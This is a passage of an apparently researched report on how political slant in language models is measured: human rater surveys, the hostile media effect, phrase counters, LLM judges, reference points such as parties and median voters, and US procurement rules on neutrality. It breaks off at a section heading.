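An independent team still has to choose a judge, and the choice can change the ranking. Phan and colleagues rescored six commercial models with four different judges. On the average of the two scores, GPT-5.5 ranked first when it was the judge and fourth with each of the other three. This contradicts the paper's statement that the order stayed the same, although little more than a point separated the top four when GPT-5.5 was the judge.

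## Who judges whether a text is slanted

In Phan and colleagues' test, changing the judge changed the ranking even though the models' answers stayed the same. Any score for free text depends on its scorer in this way, whether that is a person, a program that counts phrases or another language model.

### People as raters

A human rater reads an answer and reports which side it seems to favour. Raters can react to tone, order and omission without being given a list of techniques to look for. Slant matters mostly because it affects readers, so their impressions are useful even when mistaken.

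The best-known survey of this kind supplied the Washington Post's questions. The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies, then had Americans compare pairs of answers without being told which models had written them. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 evaluations from 10,007 people, or 18 per person.

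Harrison's *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (2025) reports that raters saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a slant in the models of all eight companies and Democrats in those of seven, though Republicans saw a stronger one. Raters perceived the strongest left slant in OpenAI's models, four times as strong as in Google's.

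One question was whether the United States should abolish the death penalty. Alibaba's model argued for abolition because an execution allows no second chance, and it left out victims' families and deterrence. Raters placed this answer on the left. Google's model gave strong arguments for both sides, and raters placed its answer as neutral. They also placed an answer from Amazon's Nova fairly far to the right, as Hall notes in *AI’s Political Architecture*, so they were not marking every AI answer as left-wing.

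The researchers also told the models to take a neutral stance. Raters then saw less slant, especially if they were Republicans, and trusted the answers more. The new answers were more likely to contain words such as "balance", "complex" and "careful". But an answer can call for "careful consideration" and still give one side all the better arguments, so the ratings alone cannot show whether the new answers were more balanced or only sounded that way.

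The team repeated the survey with the main models available in late summer 2025. Raters put Grok furthest to the left, and Gemini was the only major model without a noticeable left lean. Even Democrats saw a left slant in three of the five models.

OpenAI responded to the original study by stressing its efforts to be neutral. The researchers replied in Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds* that they had measured perceptions rather than motives, and that "the models look left-slanted to users by default". That claim is narrower than saying the models are slanted, because a reader's politics also affects what looks slanted.

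### The hostile media effect

In *The Hostile Media Phenomenon*, Vallone, Ross and Lepper (1985) showed 144 Stanford students 36 minutes of American network news about the 1982 massacre of civilians in two refugee camps in Beirut. The students rated the coverage from 1 (biased against Israel) to 9 (biased in its favour), with 5 as fair. Pro-Israeli students gave an average rating of 2.9 and pro-Arab students 6.7. Each side thought the same programmes favoured the other, a pattern now known as the hostile media effect.

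The study found two causes of the disagreement about fairness. First, people who believe that the facts mostly support their side will find an even-handed report unfair. Second, pro-Israeli and pro-Arab students perceived different content. The pro-Israeli students recalled 16% of the references to Israel as favourable and 57% as unfavourable, while the pro-Arab students recalled 42% as favourable and 26% as unfavourable. The two groups still disagreed about fairness after the researchers adjusted for these differences in perception, so both causes seem to contribute.

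Choosing better-informed raters would not necessarily help. On both sides, students who considered themselves more knowledgeable saw more bias against their own side. Neutral students gave an average rating of 3.8, closer to the pro-Israeli group's, but the ratings of the more knowledgeable among them were about midway between the two sides'. The effect also depends on how much people care. Pilot studies run after the 1980 presidential election used articles about the election and found no such pattern, and most participants had no strong feelings about the candidates.

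A simple model shows what this does to a survey of AI answers. Let s be the slant that an impartial reader would report, with negative numbers for left. Suppose that Republicans see the answers as r points further left than that, and Democrats see them as d points further right. With equal numbers of each, the average rating is

s + (d − r) / 2.

With invented values of s = −0.5, r = 1 and d = 0.2, Republicans report −1.5, Democrats report −0.3 and the average is −0.9. The average of a sample balanced by party equals s only if r and d are equal. The gap between the parties equals r + d, so the survey measures that sum but not r or d separately.

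The Democrats' ratings are therefore the most informative part of the survey. A Democrat who is quick to see hostility to their own side, or who mistakes congenial arguments for plain facts, will understate a left slant. If Democrats still report one, it probably exists. The Republicans' ratings are a weaker guide to its size, because the hostile media effect would lead them to exaggerate it.

### Approval from both sides of an issue

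In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) divided raters by their position on each issue instead of by party. They adapted 200 prompts from Reddit posts on 20 issues, such as abortion and school vouchers, and collected 1,600 model answers. Each of 7,434 Americans stated a position on four issues and rated one answer on each without knowing which model wrote it. The table gives average approval on a scale from 0 to 1.

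| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Llama Maverick, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT 5.4, told to argue the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT 5.4, told to argue the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT 5.4, told to give each side a paragraph | 0.68 | 0.69 |

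Four of the five default answers pleased liberals more than conservatives, which is consistent with the earlier survey. Grok's answers pleased both sides about equally, but neither very much. The averages are more reliable than any single answer's score, which comes from only about 19 people.

The study also shows that readers object only weakly to slant in their own favour. Their agreement with "This AI response is fair" was at most 2 percentage points lower for balanced answers than for answers that argued only the reader's side. Ratings of approval, bias, fairness and inclusion of the reader's view were also strongly correlated, so a reader asked about bias may mostly be reporting approval.

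Hall found that Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave unslanted answers the highest marks for quality. But the raters in his survey also decided which answers were slanted, and some may have classed an answer they agreed with as unslanted. Stray and colleagues set the slant in advance through their instructions to the model, and their participants approved of one-sided answers that favored their own views somewhat more than balanced ones.

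Some people also object to balance itself. One participant wrote of school vouchers that "There are not two sides of this coin". On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26 points lower for the balanced answer than for the one on their side. On moving police funding to social services, liberals' approval was 14 points lower. The balanced answers gave each side one paragraph, and Stray and colleagues attribute these drops to disapproval of including the other side at all.

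### Scoring a text by its phrases

A word-based classifier avoids these reactions because it uses only counts of words or phrases to assign a text a party label or a position between the parties. Rozado used the Congressional Record, the transcript of debates in the US Congress, to find 1,000 two-word phrases that Democrats use disproportionately and 1,000 that Republicans do. He then looked for the phrases in text written by language models.

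One simple way to turn such counts into a score is to give phrase i the weight

wᵢ = log₂(Rᵢ / Dᵢ),

where Rᵢ and Dᵢ are the numbers of times Republicans and Democrats use it per million words. If a text contains phrase i nᵢ times, its slant is the average weight

Σ nᵢwᵢ / Σ nᵢ.

Suppose Democrats say "gun violence" 80 times per million words and Republicans say it 20 times, while Democrats say "death tax" 8 times and Republicans say it 64 times. The weight is −2 for "gun violence" and +3 for "death tax". A text with three mentions of "gun violence" and one of "death tax" scores (−6 + 3) / 4 = −0.75, which is on the Democratic side.

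The method is inexpensive and gives the same result every time, but it ignores how the text uses a phrase. An article that mocks the term "death tax" scores as more Republican each time it quotes the term. The two invented answers about the minimum wage might contain none of the listed phrases, so this method would miss the order and hedging that made them slanted.

### When a classifier learns the wrong difference

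More elaborate classifiers learn their word weights from examples. A support vector machine, for instance, finds the weights that best separate two groups of texts. *Language and Ideology in Congress* (2011) used one to predict US senators' ideological positions from their speeches with 92% accuracy. Such high accuracy shows that the groups use different words, but the difference may not be ideological.

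Hirst, Riabinin and Graham (2010), in *Party status as a confound in the automatic classification of political speech*, pointed out a weakness in an earlier version of that work. 44 of the 50 strongly liberal or conservative senators in its test set also appeared in the training data, so the program might have learned to recognise individual speaking styles. Accuracy fell as low as 52% with moderate senators.

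In one experiment, a classifier was trained on speeches from question period in the Canadian Parliament, when the Liberals governed and conservatives were in opposition. It identified a member's side with 96.9% accuracy, compared with 65.5% for labelling everyone a Liberal. But some of the most useful words reflected the parties' roles in Parliament. "Hon" and "member" pointed to the Liberals, because ministers answer "the hon. member for" a district, and "why" pointed to the conservatives, because the opposition asks the questions.

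The researchers then tested the classifier on a later parliament, in which the Conservatives governed and the Liberals were in opposition. Accuracy fell to 43.3%, below the 55.8% from labelling everyone a Conservative. Training on the later parliament and testing on the earlier one gave 34.5%, the same score as calling every member a conservative. These low scores don't prove that the classifier had learned to recognise government and opposition and so confused the parties when they switched roles, because it may have put nearly everyone in one group.

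Two other results are better evidence that the classifier did not rely on ideology. Four of the ten words that best identified Liberals in the first parliament were among the ten that best identified Conservatives in the second. And when the researchers added the left-wing opposition parties to the conservative ones, accuracy in the first parliament's question period fell only from 96.9% to 95.6%. A classifier that relied on ideology should have struggled with a group that combined socialists and conservatives.

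In the same question period, tone alone was enough to identify a member's side 81% of the time, because governments praise and oppositions criticise. Tone was measured by how far a member's positive words outnumbered the negative ones. A classifier trained on such speeches might place a chatbot that sounds positive with whichever party was in power. A later study, Hirst, Riabinin and colleagues' *Text to ideology or text to party status?* (2014), found that classification depended more on ideology in the European Parliament, which has no division between government and opposition.

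A classifier's accuracy also depends on whose texts it classifies. Cohen and Ruths (2013), in *Classifying Political Orientation on Twitter*, trained and tested the same type of classifier on three groups of American users. It correctly identified the party of 91% of politicians, 84% of users who stated their politics in their profiles, and 68% of ordinary users who sometimes mentioned politics. Democrats made up 60% of the last group, so always guessing "Democrat" would have been nearly as accurate. Ordinary Democrats and Republicans wrote about much the same topics and used few phrases that distinguished them.

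Models' answers raise the same difficulty, since an explanation of tax policy differs from a speech or a campaign tweet. *The Congressional Classification Challenge* advises "extreme caution" when applying a political classifier to a different kind of text. It also found that scores which easily predicted a legislator's party gave very little information about ideology within the party. A phrase score may show that a model's vocabulary resembles one party's, but it does not establish how far left or right the model's text is.

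### Language models as judges

An LLM judge is given a text and written instructions, and outputs whatever the instructions specify. In *Poli-Bias*, the judge scored pairs of answers from 0 to 3 on each of five kinds of bias, supported each score with quotations and named the country that the difference favoured. Unlike a phrase counter, a judge can distinguish a text that uses a slogan from one that quotes it. It is also much cheaper than a survey. Hall told Harrison that large surveys cost too much to run regularly.

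*Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), an audit of 26 models, found that the models often labelled neutral news articles as left-leaning and detected far-left text better than far-right text. A model with these biases, used as a judge, would make other models look further left than they are. A left-leaning judge might be expected to do almost the reverse, mistaking left-leaning text for neutral and so hiding a model's slant. A model's own score on political questionnaires did not significantly predict its errors, although 26 models are too few to rule out a modest link. Researchers therefore can't correct a judge's scores just by looking up its position on the Political Compass.

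Judges also respond to information about the author. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025) had models rate texts on social and political subjects, and found that the ratings changed when the models were told that a particular model or a person of a particular nationality had written the text. In *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026), Claude scored texts 0.28 points higher on average when they carried a rival company's label, while Gemini scored them 0.18 points lower. That experiment used only four texts, and the effect varied widely between them.

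Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tested the effect of labels separately from that of writing style. Ten models judged sets of constraints for a story, which contain no prose that a judge could identify as its own. Without labels showing who had chosen each set, the judges showed no preference for their own choices. Labelling a set as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another model's lowered it, whether or not the label was true.

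These labels named companies, models and nationalities rather than political parties. A label such as "written by a Republican" could plausibly shift a score too, but these experiments don't measure by how much. The closest check is in *Poli-Bias*, where hiding the countries' names had only a minor effect on the judge's scores, which is reassuring for that judge and task.

### Why agreement is not accuracy

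Researchers often defend a judge by showing that other judges agree with it, but judges can agree because they make the same mistakes. Suppose that three judges each wrongly label 30 of 100 neutral texts as left-leaning. If they all make the mistake on the same 30 texts, they agree every time and the majority is wrong 30% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong with a probability of

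0.3³ + 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 = 0.216.

The second panel is more accurate, although its judges all agree on only 37% of the texts. Models trained on similar text with similar methods may well resemble the first panel. Agreement with a person doesn't establish accuracy either. A small OpenAI model matched the categories Schaul's reporter assigned in 98% of cases, which shows that a program can apply the reporter's rule consistently but not that the rule is good.

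Blind scoring, which hides the author's identity from the judge, removes the effect of labels like those Chae and colleagues tested, but it cannot hide the politics of the text. Even if a researcher replaces "Obama" and "Reagan" with "Politician A" and "Politician B", a description of their policies will still reveal their parties.

A panel of judge models from several companies reduces the effect of any one judge's errors, including a preference for models from its own company. *Poli-Bias* used Claude as its main judge, tested no models from Claude's maker, Anthropic, and rescored everything with GLM-4.7, from a Chinese company. The two judges' rankings were consistent with each other. But if nearly all models share a political tendency, adding judges from more companies does not add political variety. Researchers can recruit Democrats and Republicans for a human panel, but they have no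 equally simple way to assemble a politically balanced panel of models.

Checking a judge against people can expose shared errors if the check measures the right thing. Fu and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.63 between judges and three volunteers from their own laboratory, in a condition they chose because the judges agreed least there. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues reported 0.85. Correlation shows whether judges and people put answers in a similar order, but it ignores a constant difference. If a judge placed every answer one point further left than people did, the correlation could still be perfect, but the model's reported lean would be wrong by one point. A useful check also measures the average difference between judge and people, separately for raters from each party.

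### Moving the edge of "neutral"

Even a judge that puts answers in the right order has to decide where "neutral" ends. In this invented example, a judge scores 100 answers from one model on a scale from −3 (strongly left) to +3 (strongly right):

| Score | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 2 | 8 | 40 | 30 | 14 | 4 | 2 |

A researcher wants to report how many answers lean each way, and could draw the boundaries of the neutral category in several places:

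| Scores counted as neutral | Left | Neutral | Right | Reported lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 only | 50 | 30 | 20 | 30 points left |
| −1 to +1 | 10 | 84 | 6 | 4 points left |
| 0 and +1 | 50 | 44 | 6 | 44 points left |
| −1 and 0 | 10 | 70 | 20 | 10 points right |

The model's answers are the same in every row. Widening the neutral category equally on both sides nearly eliminates the lean, because most of the left-leaning answers lean only slightly. Widening it on only one side can increase the lean or reverse it. Few researchers would openly choose either of the last two rules, but a judge that treats mild versions of one side's arguments as common sense could apply one without anyone noticing.

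The choice of boundary also matters in real data. In the replication of the Washington Post's test, most of GPT-5.5's answers were left of centre, but few were solidly left. A similar boundary also explains why the reversal rates in POLI-SHIFT varied so much between judges.

Publishing the whole distribution of scores lets readers choose their own boundary between neutral and slanted. The average score, −0.34 in this example, stays the same however wide the neutral category is, but it depends on which answers the judge scores as 0.

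## What a tilt is measured against

Deciding which answers score 0 means choosing a reference point. Every measure of political tilt needs one, because a tilt is a distance:

tilt = the model's position − the reference point.

Two researchers can agree about what a model wrote and still disagree about its tilt, because they measure from different places.

### One answer on tariffs, five reference points

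In an invented country, the left-wing party opposes a 10% tariff on all imports and the right-wing party supports it. A user asks a model whether the tariff is a good idea, and the model writes:

"A 10% tariff on all imports would raise prices for consumers and invite retaliation against exporters. It would also protect some factory jobs and bring in revenue. Most of the evidence suggests that the costs would exceed the benefits."

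A judge scores this answer −1 on a scale from −2 (strongly against the tariff) to +2 (strongly for it). The positions in the table are also invented.

| Reference point | Where it lies | Label for the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Zero of the scale | 0 | 1 point left |
| Median voter | −1 | Neutral |
| Midpoint between the parties (at −2 and +1) | −0.5 | 0.5 points left |
| Consensus of economists | −1.5 | 0.5 points right |
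| Equal space for both sides | Half the words each | Left (28 words against, 11 for) |

The zero point of a political test, such as the centre of the Political Compass Test, depends on the test's questions and their weights. The median voter's position, which has as many voters on one side as on the other, depends on the country and the year. Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rangel (2025), in *Assessing political bias and value misalignment in generative artificial intelligence*, used a similar reference point, comparing ChatGPT with the average American. *Language models and political bias* compared four models with answers to Brazil's 2022 election survey, because scales from English-speaking countries may not suit Brazil. But averages can mislead. If half the voters strongly support a tariff and half strongly oppose it, the average is 0, a position that nobody holds.

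The midpoint between parties doesn't account for how many people vote for each. Expert consensus settles only part of the question, since economists can estimate how far a tariff would raise prices but have no special authority on whether saving a factory town is worth the higher prices. Whether an answer gives each side equal space depends on what the scorer counts. The answer above gives two costs and two benefits, so it would be scored as balanced if the scorer counted arguments.

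### Swedish parties as the reference point

Researchers can at least look up the positions of real parties. Before Sweden's election on September 13, 2026, *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with the eight parties in parliament. The researchers took 97 policy proposals from three voting advice applications, which also record the parties' positions, and added 10 of their own. They combined these 107 issues with 77 writing tasks from IssueBench, each in a neutral, a positive and a negative version, which gave 148,302 requests across the six models. Gemini 2.5 Flash classified the resulting texts, and the researchers scored them from −2 (only against the proposal) to +2 (only for it).

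The distance between a model and a party is

D = (|b₁ − p₁| + |b₂ − p₂| + … + |b₉₇ − p₉₇|) / 97,

where bᵢ is the model's average score on issue i with the neutral prompts and pᵢ is the party's position. These are the distances to four of the parties, from left to right:

| Model | Left Party | Social Democrats | Moderates | Sweden Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.72 | 1.48 | 1.60 | 1.72 |
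| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.72 | 1.45 | 1.60 | 1.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.73 | 1.49 | 1.58 | 1.71 |
| Mistral Large | 1.71 | 1.45 | 1.59 | 1.74 |
| GPT | 1.78 | 1.52 | 1.56 | 1.68 |
| Grok 4.3 | 1.92 | 1.49 | 1.49 | 1.57 |

All six models were closest to the centre-left Social Democrats, but after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, no model was significantly closer to one party than to another. Chalmers University of Technology's press release, *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), presents this as evidence that most models are near the middle of Swedish politics.

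These distances may also reflect how strongly each party words its positions. The parties' positions are always −2, −1, +1 or +2, never 0. A model that wrote balanced text on every issue would score 0 throughout, so its distance to a party would be the average strength of that party's positions. Its closest party would be the one that most often chose "agree" or "disagree" over the "completely" options, whatever its politics. A party that used strong and mild options equally often would be 1.5 away, which is close to the Social Democrats' measured distance. This matters most for GPT, which wrote mainly neutral texts on 77 of the 107 issues.

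The prompts may also have hidden a lean. The paper's example of a neutral prompt is a request for an essay "on why Sweden should adopt the Euro", which invites an argument in favour. No model wrote mainly negative texts on any issue. The five models other than Grok scored +0.83 on average for introducing a third legal gender, which the Left Party supports, and +0.79 for repealing the Gender Recognition Act, which the nationalist Sweden Democrats support. Models that go along with proposals from both sides will look moderate on average.

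The finding about Grok is more secure, because all six models received the same prompts. Grok scored −0.46 on the third legal gender and +1.92 on the repeal, so it took the conservative side whether that meant opposing a proposal or supporting one. On requiring health and education staff to report undocumented migrants, it scored +1.22, while the others averaged −0.03. But the researchers had not yet finished checking the classifier against human readers.

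### Danish voters and their closest party

In Denmark, researchers gave several models statements from candidate tests, which match voters with candidates. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers*, all the models came out at or left of the centre, near the Social Democratic Party and The Alternative, a green party.

In a second experiment, which used a different reference point, the researchers built fictitious voters from real candidates' answers and asked the models which party each voter should choose. The models recommended the Red–Green Alliance, the Moderates and Liberal Alliance disproportionately often, while some models never ranked the Conservatives, Venstre or the Denmark Democrats first. Because the three favoured parties are on the left, in the centre and on the right respectively, a left-right score would largely miss this pattern, although it matters a great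 deal to the overlooked parties.

### Placing models and parties on one map

In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) had models vote on 2,701 real motions from the Netherlands, 10,584 from Norway and 2,480 from Spain. The models saw only the part of each motion that proposes an action and had to answer "for" or "against", though they could also abstain on the Spanish motions.

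To turn votes into positions, the researchers used the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, in which political scientists rate parties on two scales. One runs from the economic left to the economic right. The other runs from green and libertarian values to traditional and nationalist ones. A method called partial least squares regression finds weights for the motions that best connect the parties' votes with these ratings. For each scale, the result has the form

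position = c + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ,

where vⱼ is +1 for a vote in favour of motion j and −1 for a vote against, wⱼ is the motion's weight, and c is a constant. The researchers fitted the formula to the parties alone and then entered the models' votes.

In an invented example with c = 5, a motion to raise the minimum wage has a weight of −1.5 and a motion to cut company taxes has one of +1.5. A party that votes for the first and against the second scores 5 − 1.5 − 1.5 = 2, which is on the left. A model that votes for both scores 5, which is in the centre.

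When the researchers left out each party in turn and predicted its position from its votes, their predictions explained 81–97% of the variation in the experts' ratings. The method therefore works well for parties. In the Netherlands, it placed the models at about 4 to 6 on the economic scale, near the middle. It placed them somewhat further left in Norway, and closest to the centre-left PSOE and two Catalan parties in Spain.

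A simple count of matching votes showed a clearer lean. In all three countries the models agreed most with left-wing parties and least with parties on the right, such as Spain's VOX. The formula may have shown a weaker lean because erratic votes mostly cancel out in it, which leaves a model near c. Most of the models were small and old, including Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5, so some of their votes were probably erratic. The count can also mislead, because a model that votes "for" too readily will agree most with whichever parties support the most motions.

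Chen and colleagues also measured each model against its own answers, which doesn't require voters or experts to define what is neutral. They compared the model's vote on a motion attributed to a named party with its vote on the same motion without a party name. Naming a right-wing party reduced support in most models, and GPT-4o mini showed this pattern strongly in all three countries.

### Why European and American results can differ

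Röttger and colleagues found that all ten of their models were closer to Democratic than to Republican voters, while the adapted test in Sweden found no clear party preference. The number of parties alone could produce this contrast. Suppose a model is at −1 on a common left-right scale. In a country with parties at −2 and +4, it is closer to the left-wing party and 2 points left of the midpoint. In a country with parties at −5, −3, −1, +1 and +3, it matches the middle party.

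Bruinsma and colleagues suggest that Sweden's politics is also further left, for instance on taxes and welfare. But the two studies used different models, languages and issues. The American study compared the models' answers with those of visitors to a voting website, while the Swedish study compared them with official party positions. To isolate the effect of the reference point, researchers would have to compare the same answers with party positions in both countries.

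### When a party moves and the model does not

A model's score can change even if its answers do not. If the right-wing party in the tariff example moved from +1 to +2, the midpoint would move from −0.5 to 0, and the same answer would go from 0.5 points left to 1 point left. If the two parties swapped positions on tariffs, the same answer would count as right-wing. Parties do change their positions on trade. The Republican Party mostly supported free trade before Donald Trump led it and has since backed broad tariffs.

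A small change in a party's positions can alter a close ranking. In the Swedish study, a party that moved one step on one issue, from "completely agree" to "agree", would change its distance from a model by up to 1/97, or about 0.010. Grok's distances to the Social Democrats and the Moderates differed by about 0.002, so one such move by a party could have given Grok a new closest party. Researchers who track a model over time can avoid this problem by scoring its new answers against both the old and the current party positions.

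### When accuracy and balance conflict

When most studies support one side, a model cannot both reflect the evidence and treat the two sides equally, as with paired requests for research. If the evidence favours the same political side often enough, training a model to be truthful might produce a tilt.

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues tested this idea in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024). They trained reward models, which score a language model's answers during RLHF so that the developer can train it towards the high-scoring ones. They used three sizes of the open model Pythia and four sets of true and false statements, covering science, facts from Wikipedia, questions that often attract false answers, and simple facts about the world. This produced 12 reward models, one for each pairing of model size and dataset, which then scored 13,855 pairs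 of left-wing and right-wing statements on matching topics. Eleven of the 12 gave the left-wing statements a higher average score, and the gap usually grew with the model's size.

The researchers at least partly ruled out political content and writing style as simple explanations for the lean. Political content made up about 2% of one dataset and less than 1% of the others, and the lean remained after they removed it. Style could have caused the lean if, for example, false statements and right-wing statements both contained more negations. But a basic model that used only short word sequences reproduced the pattern on just one of the four datasets.

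The experiment still does not show that left-wing views are truer. If their truth explained the lean, the lean should be largest on topics where the evidence matters most. Adding the paper's general and topic-specific estimates, with negative numbers favouring the left, gives a lean of −0.23 on labour unions but only −0.07 on climate change. The right-wing statements scored higher on taxation (+0.03) and the death penalty (+0.15). Many of the statements are also value judgements that no set of facts could make true or false.

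Fulay and colleagues acknowledge that their reward models may have learned quirks of the datasets instead of truth, and that GPT-3.5, which wrote the political statements, may have introduced a bias. They also did not compare their results with training on material unrelated to truth. That comparison matters because, in Kamal and colleagues' later experiments, political and neutral training texts changed models' Political Compass scores in much the same way. Fulay and colleagues also found a left lean in three ordinary reward models, so training for truth is not the only thing that can produce one.

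### Conflicts that fit no left-right axis

For conflicts between countries, *Poli-Bias* compares a model's analyses with each other instead of with a political centre, because a person's view of Ethiopia's dispute with Eritrea is weak evidence of their view of taxes. The model analyses an invented attack by one country on another, then the same attack with the two countries' names exchanged. The judge scores the difference between the two analyses from 0 to 15.

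Two long answers always differ somewhat, so the researchers needed a second reference point. They compared 16 main pairs of countries in conflict or political tension with 16 control pairs. Half of the control pairs were fictional countries, and half were real countries with no recent conflict, such as France and Germany. All seven models treated the main pairs less evenly than the controls, by 0.50 to 2.11 points.

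Subtracting the control score changes how the models compare. GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.5-122B had similar scores on the main pairs, 4.53 and 4.96. But GPT-OSS-20B also scored 3.75 on the controls, so only 0.78 points reflect the countries involved, compared with 2.11 for Qwen3.5-122B. Part of the Qwen model's gap comes from the 22.3% of main pairs in which it rejected a scenario as false for one country but not the other. China–Taiwan had the highest average score across the models, 5.33, and Ethiopia–Eritrea the lowest, 2.89.

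The swap assumes that the countries are interchangeable once the facts of the scenario are fixed. A model might rate an attack by one country as more plausible because of that country's history, and some readers would call that knowledge rather than bias. The test measures unequal treatment but does not determine whether it is justified.

### What the US government requires

The US government requires the language models it buys to be neutral, but has not chosen a reference point for neutrality. President Trump's executive order of July 23, 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), sets two principles for these purchases. The first, truth-seeking, includes accuracy and acknowledging uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate responses in favor of ideological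 dogmas".

The order's only example of such a dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), which it describes at length and takes to include the use of concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. It does not define "neutral" or "nonpartisan", and it gives no example of a right-wing dogma. Its ban on building partisan judgements into a model covers only intentional ones, and exempts those that the user asks for or can easily see. An unintended tilt might therefore not break that rule.

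The Office of Management and Budget followed in December 2025 with a guidance memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). Agencies must ask sellers for a use policy, documentation of the model, user guides and a way to report outputs that violate the principles. They may also ask for the results of bias tests, and the memo gives paired prompts as an example. It sets no passing score and lets the seller choose the method. The choice of method could decide the result, because a model can do well on paired prompts and still lean left on open questions, as GPT-5.5 did. The memo also does not explain what a model should do when the two principles conflict, as they would on a question where the evidence mostly supports one party.

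Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing rules, and the guidance expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, then drafted a standard contract clause. Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies objected to the draft, including its section on unbiased AI (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The agency issued a final version at the start of October without waiting for formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). It took effect on October 19, according to Robles (2026) in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*. The Pentagon issued its own purchasing guidance on the two principles later that month (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

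### Can a model be neutral at all?

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) argues that no model could fully meet such a demand. A moderate view is a political position too, so there is no neutral point between left and right. Taking no position favours whichever side is already stronger. Training data and human raters also introduce biases. Because a model's output is partly random, even a model that is neutral on average will sometimes write a biased answer.

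They do not conclude that developers should give up. Instead, they propose eight ways to approximate neutrality, each with a cost:

| Approximation | What it involves | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines to answer | The user gets no help |
| Avoidance | The model gives related facts without answering | The facts may confuse or seem to endorse a side |
| Reasonable pluralism | The model presents all reasonable views | Someone must decide which views are reasonable |
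| Output transparency | The answer carries a label describing its bias | A biased answer can persuade despite its label |
| Uniform neutrality | All users get much the same answer | The model cannot adapt to the user |
| Reflective neutrality | The model mirrors the user's own leaning | It may reinforce the user's biases |
| System transparency | The developer publishes the model's known biases | The biases remain |
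| Neutrality through diversity | Models with different leanings coexist | Users may get contradictory answers |

Some of these standards are incompatible. The models that gave Republican-like answers to a self-described conservative in Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment violated uniform neutrality by doing what reflective neutrality requires. Similarly, GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 chose opposite parties in Convovo's election study, so each was one-sided, but together they make the available models more diverse.

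One objection is that a model cannot get closer to true neutrality if true neutrality does not exist. Fisher and colleagues reply with the philosopher Joseph Raz's view that neutrality is a matter of degree. This reply works once someone has chosen a standard. If the standard is helping both parties equally well, models can be compared by how close they come to it. But Raz's view does not show that equal help is closer to true neutrality than agreement with the median voter is.

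Fisher and colleagues' claim that silence favours the stronger side is also open to dispute. They judge neutrality by its consequences here, but elsewhere they describe those consequences as too uncertain to evaluate. If neutrality means applying the same rule to both sides, a model can be neutral by declining to endorse any candidate. They accept that some narrower forms of neutrality may be possible for people who already share values such as tolerance. They also give reasons not to want neutrality, including that many people prefer models that agree with them and that one side's sources may be less reliable.

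Their own test of four models shows how much the results depend on the standard. They decided that questions based on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights should get a direct answer, without a survey of opposing views. GPT-4o answered 64.6% of them directly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several viewpoints on 68.8%, which counted against it. Someone who considered these rights open to debate would have ranked the two models the other way round. Dropping fringe questions from the replication of the Washington Post's test was the same kind of decision.

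## Whether different tests of the same model agree

How far a model seems to lean depends on the reference point, but most tests have placed most models to the left of whichever point they used. The tests have different faults, so a fault in one kind may not affect another. A forced choice can exaggerate a slight preference, but some tests had people rate answers that models wrote freely, and even the Democrats among them saw a left slant in many of those answers. Raters' own politics can affect their ratings, but a questionnaire with a fixed scoring rule has no raters.

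Agreement between different tests is the best argument that a real tilt exists. Psychologists call this convergent validity. If different methods of measuring the same thing agree, their separate faults probably don't explain the agreement. Suppose four tests have unrelated faults, and each is equally likely to make a model with no tilt look left-wing or right-wing. All four would then put the model on the left only one time in 16. POLI-SHIFT gave a small example of agreement between methods, in which loaded wording moved stances the same way in multiple choice and in free text.

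The argument fails if the tests share a fault. Let a model's scores on two tests be

X₁ = T + S + E₁ and X₂ = T + S + E₂,

where T is its tilt, S is the effect of a fault that both tests share, and E₁ and E₂ are the effects of each test's own faults. If these vary independently from model to model, and E₁ and E₂ have the same variance, the correlation between the tests is

r = (Var T + Var S) / (Var T + Var S + Var E).

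T and S play the same part in this formula, so a set of models that differed only in how they reacted to the shared fault could produce as high a correlation as a set that differed in tilt. A fault that moved every model equally would not affect the correlation, but it would put all the models on the same side. Nearly every default test has at least one possible shared fault, because it includes no information about the user and the model may assume the same kind of person is asking each time.

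### Four methods in one study

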